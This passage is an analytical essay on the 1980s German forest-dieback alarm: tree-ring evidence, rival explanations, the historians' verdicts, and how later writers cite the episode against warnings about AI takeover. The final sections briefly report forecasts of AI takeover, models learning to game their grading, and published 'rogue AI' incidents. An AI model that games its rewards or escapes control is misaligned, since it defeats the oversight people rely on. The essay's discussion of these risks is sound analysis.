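The strongest case for damage far from industry concerns the silver fir, the species that first alarmed Schütt. In *Schädigung, Absterben und Erholung der Weißtanne*, a summary of tree-ring research in Bavaria, Elling measures harm by missing rings. A badly weakened fir may form no ring in some years, and researchers find these gaps by comparing its rings with those of other trees. In 40 cores from 20 firs east of Hanau, near Frankfurt, 263 rings were missing, starting in the early 1950s. A nearly undamaged stand deep in the Bavarian Alps had no missing rings.

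Across many Bavarian stands, the share of firs with missing rings ranged from 0 to 95 percent. Elling compared this share with the sulfur content of spruce needles in each region, an indicator of local pollution between 1977 and 1982, and found a highly significant correlation. Growth rose again during the 1980s as sulfur dioxide fell, most clearly close to power stations. Critics rejected his explanation, citing a proposed limit for protecting forests on difficult sites, an annual mean of 25 micrograms of sulfur dioxide per cubic metre. Elling replied that this limit could not reliably protect even spruce, and that the far more sensitive fir needs a limit of about 10 micrograms.

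The main rival explanation is the weather, to which Heinrich Spiecker's group in Freiburg attributes the firs' weak period. In the Vosges, across the Rhine from the Black Forest, a climate model reproduces both the long-term growth of firs on 200 plots and their short crises. Droughts played a key role there. Elling accepts that the drought of 1976 killed many firs, but argues that sulfur had already made them vulnerable. In the dry year of 1934, before the pollution became heavy, firs at a site in Franconia lost little growth, while spruces formed extremely narrow rings. In his account, sulfur dioxide also made firs more sensitive to frost, and fungi then killed trees whose roots lacked sugars.

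This explanation accounts for more of the Bavarian evidence than weather alone, because drought would not by itself produce a pattern that matches sulfur in the needles. But regions with more sulfur may also have differed in climate or soil, and the growth of the 1980s partly reflects recovery from the dry 1970s. Büntgen, Tegel and colleagues (2014) still found the causes of the dieback hard to separate in *Placing unprecedented recent fir growth in a European-wide and Holocene-long context*. Their tree-ring dataset was the largest for any single conifer and ran from 962 to 2011. They describe the fir's recent growth as unprecedented in that record.

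Elling found that middle-aged firs generally recovered, but some old ones grew better for a time and then died, probably because they could not rebuild their roots. By making the air cleaner, the controls therefore probably saved many firs. But fir was unusually sensitive, so its history is not representative of the spruce, pine, beech and oak that made up most of the forest.

### Ulrich's defence

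Ulrich had answered an earlier, milder article by Kandler at length in 1989. According to Schäfer, Ulrich argued into the 2000s that the damage had stopped spreading only because his warnings had led to lower emissions. In a 2004 interview with *Die Zeit*, he recalled having given his hypothesis an 80 to 85 percent chance of being right. He also said he had deliberately made the early warnings emotional because his more sober reports had achieved nothing.

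Some of his former students still take the same view. Uwe Paar said in 2009 that he did not believe the forests would have withstood another 20 years of acid rain. This is a slower disaster than the one in the 1981 headlines, and good growth in the 1980s does not refute it. Ernst Hildebrand, another former student, compares such a forest to a patient with high blood pressure who looks and feels well but is ill. The forest's equivalent of high blood pressure would be a low magnesium supply or soil saturated with nitrogen.

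In 2007 a handbook by Elling and three colleagues turned this way of thinking into a definition. A forest ecosystem counts as damaged when pollution exceeds its "critical load", the amount of deposition below which scientists know of no harmful effect on its sensitive parts. Under this definition, damage can be widespread while every tree looks healthy. The concept is useful for setting emission limits before harm appears, but exceeding a critical load does not show whether or when trees will die.

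Ulrich's theory also makes it harder to credit the emission controls with quickly saving the forests. Cutting emissions slows the arrival of new acid but does not replace the calcium and magnesium that decades of acid have washed out of the soil. If depleted soils had been about to kill the forests in 1980, the trees should have remained in danger long after the scrubbers started working. Yet the spruces in the Ore Mountains grew well again on soil that was still losing nutrients. Liming may have helped elsewhere, but it made little difference there.

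### How far the evidence shifts the odds

No one can observe what would have happened to the forests in the 1980s without scrubbers, but Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It multiplies the odds of a claim by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the evidence if the claim is false. The claim here is that pollution at its 1980 level would have killed most of the forests. The probabilities in the table are illustrative, not measured.

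| Evidence | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Belief in the claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 50% |
| The forests survived after the cuts | 0.8 | 0.98 | 45% |
| They grew well before the cuts took full effect | 0.2 | 0.9 | 15% |

Even odds are 1 to 1. Survival multiplies them by 0.8/0.98, or about 0.82, which gives a belief of 45 percent. Good growth multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, which brings the odds to 0.18 to 1 and the belief to about 15 percent.

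The forests' survival does little to settle the dispute, because even those who thought pollution was killing the trees expected them to live if it stopped in time. Tree growth in the mid-1980s is more informative, because the two sides expected different results. Sulfur dioxide emissions fell by only about a quarter between 1982 and 1986, so if the pollution of 1980 had been about to kill most trees, they should have been getting visibly worse in those years.

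The result depends heavily on how quickly pollution was expected to kill the trees. For the boldest forecasts, which gave the forests five or ten years, 0.2 is generous. Someone who expects the soil to fail over several decades, or nitrogen to fertilise the trees before it harms them, might choose 0.6, which leaves the belief at 35 percent. Other influences could also have hidden some harm. Kandler suggests that warmer and wetter weather, more carbon dioxide and better forestry all helped growth. Villagers also stopped raking up fallen needles and leaves between the 1930s and the 1950s, a practice that had cut timber production in the Bavarian state forests by 20 to 30 percent.

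The example also treats survival and earlier growth as independent evidence, although trees growing well in 1986 were likely to be alive a few years later anyway. Counting only the growth would give 18 percent instead of 15. With any choice of numbers, the claim that the controls prevented mass death cannot be more probable than the claim that mass death was coming.

### The historians' verdicts

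Most historians have been more interested in how West Germany dealt with the forecast than in whether it was right. Kenneth Anders and Frank Uekötter contributed an essay on Waldsterben to a 2004 volume on false eco-alarms, but they judge the affair a success for environmental policy and the precautionary principle. They regard the idea of rapid forest death as a cliché of the public debate, since researchers on smoke damage knew that trees die slowly. Schäfer objects that most forest scientists believed they were facing something new, to which earlier experience did not apply. He also rejects Anders and Uekötter's view that the mass media started the alarm.

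Franz-Josef Brüggemeier was more critical in an essay from the same year that traced how an environmental problem was constructed and then taken apart. Joachim Radkau, a historian of environmentalism, wrote in 2011 that reporters "could not invent this Waldsterben". Birgit Metzger sees the debate as part of an "ecological modernisation" of West Germany, in which politicians came to see economic growth and environmental protection as compatible and looked to technology for both.

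In a later assessment with Roderich von Detten, Brüggemeier and Metzger consider the debate an example of a society dealing successfully with uncertainty, because it took decisions and changed its habits while experts still disagreed about the cause. But they ask whether the exaggeration was necessary, and whether people will act against a moderate catastrophe only if they fear a great one. The history of the ordinance suggests that some public pressure was needed, since economic interests had blocked similar measures in the 1970s, but it does not show that the pressure had to come from predictions that forests would die within five years.

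Schäfer also examined the charges against the scientists. He rejects the accusation that they raised the alarm to get research money, because Ulrich and Schütt were plainly worried and nearly all the leading researchers had permanent posts. Complaints that journals censored sceptics seem to rest largely on one rejected article, which an Austrian journal printed a few months later. Heinz Ellenberg, who had led the Solling project, and Spiecker both said later that they had chosen to keep their doubts to themselves because they welcomed cleaner air. Schäfer does criticise the scientists for never giving an all-clear as plain as their warnings.

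### The forests since the 1990s

Average crown condition across all species changed little between 1984 and 2007, although it varied with the weather. In the summer of 2003 the agriculture minister, Renate Künast, announced that Waldsterben was over. That summer was very hot and dry, and the next year's survey found more crown thinning than any before it. By 2010 the share of trees in classes 2 to 4 was 23 percent.

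A severe drought began in 2018. Over the next few years Germany lost trees, mostly spruces, on roughly half a million hectares, more than 4 percent of its forest. In the 2024 federal survey, 36 percent of all trees were in classes 2 to 4. The 2022 national forest inventory still recorded about 3.7 billion cubic metres of standing timber, but also showed that the forest had lost carbon since 2017, after decades of gaining it.

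People in the 1980s expected large areas of dead trees like these, but drought and bark beetles killed these trees. A healthy spruce drowns attacking beetles in resin. Drought leaves it too little water to do so, and in warm summers the beetles produce extra generations. The losses were heaviest among spruces planted in lowlands and low hills, outside the species' natural range. By then German sulfur emissions were a small fraction of their 1980 level. Past soil acidification may have weakened some trees' roots, but it does not explain why the deaths followed the drought and were mainly among spruces.

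Spiecker warned in 2004 that the really serious damage was still to come, from climate change. Elling expected a warmer climate to strain healthy firs far less than spruces. In the western Carpathians, however, *Declining Radial Growth in Major Western Carpathian Tree Species* reports that droughts since 2000 have again weakened the fir, which had been recovering from decades of pollution.

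## Use of the episode in arguments about later warnings, including AI

People who doubt later environmental warnings often cite acid rain. *The Economist* cited it in a 1997 article against worrying about global warming, and the British science writer Matt Ridley cited it in "Apocalypse Not", a 2012 feature for *Wired*. In the full text, which he published as *A history of failed predictions of doom*, Ridley lists sixteen scares of the past half century, from population explosions to killer bees, and finds all of them exaggerated. He asks why, given that record, people should accept cataclysmic claims about climate change.

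His reasons were partly personal. As science correspondent of *The Economist* in the 1980s, he covered acid rain closely. He was "a routine alarmist, like everyone else", he told Tim Black in *Six-and-a-half billion reasons to be cheerful*, a 2010 interview for the online magazine *Spiked*. Then he began to doubt that all the trees in Germany were dying. He also complained that when a scare comes to nothing, nobody holds an inquiry and the subject drops out of the news. West German press coverage did fade, although the expert panel of 1993 and Schütt's admission of error were at least a partial reckoning.

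### Ridley's claims against the record

Ridley writes that Ulrich thought it already too late for Germany's forests, and quotes him: "They cannot be saved." In Der Spiegel, the preceding sentence is about "the first great forests", which Ulrich expected to die within five years. Ridley extends the forecast to all German forests, as the magazine's photo caption had in 1981. Ulrich's actual forecast also failed, so Ridley did not need the broader one to make his point.

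Ridley is mostly right about the outcome. He writes that there was no net loss of forest in the 1980s to reverse, and the West German inventories support this. But the forests' survival alone cannot show whether the emission laws saved them. Their good growth before most scrubbers were running is better evidence on that question, and Ridley touches on it only when he reports Spiecker's finding that Europe's forests improved throughout the decade. In the 2010 interview he also attributed the few die-offs to local pollution and none to acid rain. That is hard to reconcile with Elling's findings on silver firs, whose missing rings matched sulfur levels across much of Bavaria.

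Ridley's American evidence has a larger gap. He quotes a federal research programme that employed some 700 scientists for ten years and in 1990 found no general decline of forests due to acid rain. He leaves out the programme's 1996 assessment, which Hansen and Tickner describe in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. That assessment found no known harm to most forests, but also that sulfur and nitrogen had damaged some sensitive ones, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern states, and that more forests might suffer if deposition did not fall.

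Ridley also blames reforestation more than acid rain for the growing acidity of lakes. According to the National Academies, data pointed strongly to emissions as the cause in certain lakes and streams. Ridley had conceded in 2010 that acid rain acidified some watercourses.

### Replies from the environmental side

Carbon Commentary's *Matt Ridley says we are apocalypse junkies*, a reply published in the following days, cites a 2011 US government report which found that many sensitive areas were unlikely to recover from acidification unless deposition fell further. The reply also notes that the 1997 *Economist* article had emphasised falling metal prices, but that by 2012 copper cost more than four times as much. These are fair points against Ridley's description of acid rain as a "minor environmental nuisance", but they do not show that the forests would have died.

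Mother Jones' *50 Years After Its Discovery, Acid Rain Has Lessons for Climate Change* (2013) concedes that the feared deforestation may not have happened, but argues that the sight of browning trees in New England helped bring about a landmark law. Anders and Uekötter reached a similar conclusion about West Germany.

Hansen and Tickner tried to count how often governments regulate a danger that turns out not to exist. They collected 88 alleged cases, many from a few books by critics of regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only with at least 67 percent confidence that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. Only four cases met this standard: the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease called Southern corn leaf blight. They classed about a third of the cases as real risks, including acid rain, and found the evidence on another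 third unsettled.

In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected that the study's criteria could label a risk "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. The objection does not apply to acid rain, because the damage to American spruce and fir is documented. But that damage was enough for the study to classify the risk as "real", however far the forecasts had overshot. The classification therefore supports controls on sulfur but does not test the prediction of general forest death.

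German foresters now compare the 1980s with the drought that began in 2018. In *Waldsterben*, a lecture at the Rottenburg forestry college, Hein (2023) puts the damaged timber at 255 million cubic metres by March 2023. That is about 50 million a year, five times the extra felling that the Board of Forest Economy had wrongly predicted for 1984. Concluding from the failed alarm that German forests do not die on a large scale would have been a serious mistake.

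### From acid rain to AI

Waldsterben hardly appears in the debate about AI, and even acid rain rarely does. The Irish Times' *AI is the latest obsession of the doomsday merchants* (2023) covers nuclear war, the ozone layer, climate change and AI. In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of that Washington think tank calls AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, such as those over famine, overpopulation and peak oil. *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, a book chapter on world politics, mentions acid rain, but as one of several threats that changed how people and governments behave.

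In the Rational Optimist Society's *New Podcast*, Ridley predicts that many AIs will compete for the same resources, which will stop any one of them from taking over. This argument does not depend on what happened to the German forests.

Ben Landau-Taylor connects acid rain with AI in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an essay published in Palladium in April 2026. His series of technological apocalypses begins after the First World War, when people feared that new weapons would end civilisation, and continues through nuclear war, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming to AI. He argues that each fear develops in the same way. Intellectuals work out what would happen in an extreme case, and some then use weaker assumptions to describe it happening within a decade or two. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the story without the caveats. After twenty or thirty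 years most people lose interest, although nobody has refuted the original argument.

The forest alarm fits this pattern only in part. The press did leave out a caveat, but Ulrich, the theorist, had set the five-year deadline himself. Coverage also faded within about five years.

Landau-Taylor treats acid rain as a problem that industry solved. He writes that wealthy countries mandated cleaner technology throughout the 1970s and that acid rain is now "a thing of the past". But West Germany's main rule came in 1983, and some soils in the Ore Mountains were still losing nutrients in 2018. Ridley also disagrees with him, calling acid rain "largely" a "non-problem all along". If regulation solved a real problem, the case is poor evidence that such warnings are baseless. Landau-Taylor accepts that each prediction must be judged on its technical merits. His main complaint about the AI debate is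 that people leap from saying a catastrophe is possible to saying it is coming soon.

*AI Armageddon has replaced climate change hysteria*, a May 2026 column in The Spectator Australia, compares AI alarm with climate alarm but does not mention acid rain. The columnist suspects that prophets of AI doom are filling a gap left by declining interest in climate doom, and that educated people like such warnings because regulation creates jobs for them. Critics made a similar charge about research money against the German forest scientists. Schäfer rejected it, and even if the suspicion had been justified, it would not have shown whether the trees were dying.

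The columnist also doubts that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is near. He cites people in the industry who expect that systems based on language models will never get beyond "domain-specific tasks". By late 2026 that premise was hard to defend. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) that its general-purpose models could design new proteins, a task usually done by specialised biology models. Scott Aaronson recounted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that three computer scientists published a solution that same month to a decades-old problem about the cheapest way to connect a network, and credited the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's 6.2 Astra. These results remove one of the column's reasons for dismissing an AI takeover, though they do not show that a takeover is likely.

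### How much a list of failed alarms can support

A common reply to such lists is that a warning looks mistaken afterwards if it prompts effective action, which is known as the prevention paradox. Ridley partly grants this, writing that some predicted disasters "were averted by action". Carbon Commentary gives the ozone layer as an example and argues that the ozone hole would still be growing rapidly without limits on the chemicals that destroy ozone. Ridley disputes this example, contradicting chemistry that had won a Nobel Prize. The German forests are a weaker example because they grew well in the 1980s.

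The paradox is also open to abuse, since anyone whose forecast fails can claim that the warning worked. If no AI takeover happens, some people will credit safety measures and others will say there was never any danger. Forecasters could make this dispute easier to settle by stating in advance what they expect to see before the measures take effect. In West Germany, tree growth in the mid-1980s provided this kind of evidence.

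The choice of cases on these lists is another problem. Ridley includes nuclear winter, which was forecast only in the event of a nuclear war, and that has never occurred. He also includes plagues, and wrote in 2012 that a new global pandemic was becoming less likely. Lewis counts a 2019 warning of a pandemic with tens of millions of deaths as a failure, because Covid-19 killed 7 million. The lists omit warnings that proved right, such as those about smoking, although Ridley himself calls its link with lung cancer "ironclad". In most of the cases in the European reports to which Hansen and Tickner contributed, early warnings proved right but nobody took preventive action.

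Even taken at face value, Ridley's list gives limited reassurance. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from a short record, adds one imagined success and one imagined failure to that record. After sixteen false alarms, the estimated chance that the next one is true is (0 + 1)/(16 + 2), or about 6 percent, which would be an alarming risk of human extinction. The calculation assumes that warnings about AI belong in the same class as the sixteen earlier alarms.

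In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that past cases can offer qualitative insight into the risk of human extinction from AI but cannot justify a numerical probability. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form the reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction caused by AI has no suitable reference class. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

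Estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 vary widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put it at 3 percent and the median specialist forecaster at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts put it at 12 percent or more.

Narayanan and Kapoor use this argument against people who want to restrict AI development because of high estimates of its risk. One reader replied that uncertainty undermines low estimates as well as high ones, and the reader is right. If animal extinctions cannot justify a high probability, failed alarms about forests and famines cannot justify a confident low one. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. That principle is about policy and does not make the risk any smaller. It is also nearly the opposite of the precautionary principle, which West Germany's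 advisers had argued for in 1983.

### Comparing the two alarms

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

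The alarms about Waldsterben and AI both began with visible symptoms. Walkers could see that the trees' crowns were thin, and AI companies have published examples of misconduct by their systems. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) put OpenAI's published cases at 19. People disagree about whether such incidents are early signs of a takeover, much as they disagreed about whether thin crowns were the first stage of a fatal disease.

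The suspected cause of the forest damage was easier to study than an AI system's tendency to seize control, which nobody can measure in the way chemists could measure sulfur dioxide. Foresters also knew that high concentrations of the gas killed trees.

Engineers also already knew how to remove sulfur from a power station's emissions with a scrubber while the station kept producing electricity. AI has no equivalent remedy. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as intended, "often generalizes poorly".

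"If nobody makes AI safer" is a much less definite condition than "if emissions do not fall". A power station works without a scrubber, but a company has to make its AI do what customers want in order to sell it. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay concluded that AI has no clear baseline without safety work.

Forest scientists agreed with one another more than AI forecasters do. But the short deadlines were wrong despite the broad agreement behind the appeal of March 1983, so agreement about a cause is weak evidence for a predicted date.

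The two alarms are most alike in that people repeat the short deadlines without their qualifications. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025, presented 2027 as the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but its authors' median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2032. Landau-Taylor recounts that the scenario explained this in a footnote, and that a clarification was added to the foreword after readers took the title as a prediction of doom in 2027.

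Warnings about forests and AI differ most in what happens if people ignore a correct one. Foresters can replant a dead stand, although depleted soil may take much longer to recover. People who lost control to an AI system might never regain it. If it killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake or record it, so a list of past alarms cannot include a human extinction, however likely one had been. Such a list can still show that people often exaggerate lesser disasters.

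Narayanan and Kapoor warn that multiplying a guessed probability by an enormous loss can justify almost any measure. They prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Scrubbers come close to passing this test, because the sulfur dioxide they removed harmed people and buildings as well as trees. Halting AI development would be harder to justify this way, because it would also delay the benefits.

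### If a dated forecast fails

Christiano's three-year period ends in November 2029. Ulrich attached no probability to his five-year forecast, so he was wrong when it failed, whereas a forecaster who warns of a high risk is not necessarily mistaken if the event does not happen.

Three years without an AI takeover should count against a forecast that the risk over that period was "high", but how much depends on the probability the forecaster meant. Suppose a listener gives equal credence to two forecasters, one who puts the risk at 30 percent and one who puts it at 1 percent. If no takeover happens, the listener's confidence in the first should fall from 50 to about 41 percent. If the first forecaster had said 80 percent, the listener's confidence should fall to about 17 percent.

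The failure would be stronger evidence about timing than about whether a takeover could ever happen. Paar's slow soil disaster likewise remained possible after Ulrich's five-year deadline passed. But a forecaster who keeps moving the date should lose some credibility each time. If companies or governments changed course before 2029, the trend in how often models gamed their training before the change would also matter.

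A forecast like Christiano's is at least easier to check than a forecast of a tiny risk spread over a century. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a forecaster who knows every true probability with one who never goes below 1 percent. With a standard scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the second is worse. Testing forecasts of larger risks with short deadlines takes far fewer. If ten independent events each had a 30 percent chance of happening, there would be only about a 3 percent chance that none happened. Ten failed warnings of an AI takeover would be weaker evidence that forecasters had overestimated the risk, because the warnings would largely concern the same event.
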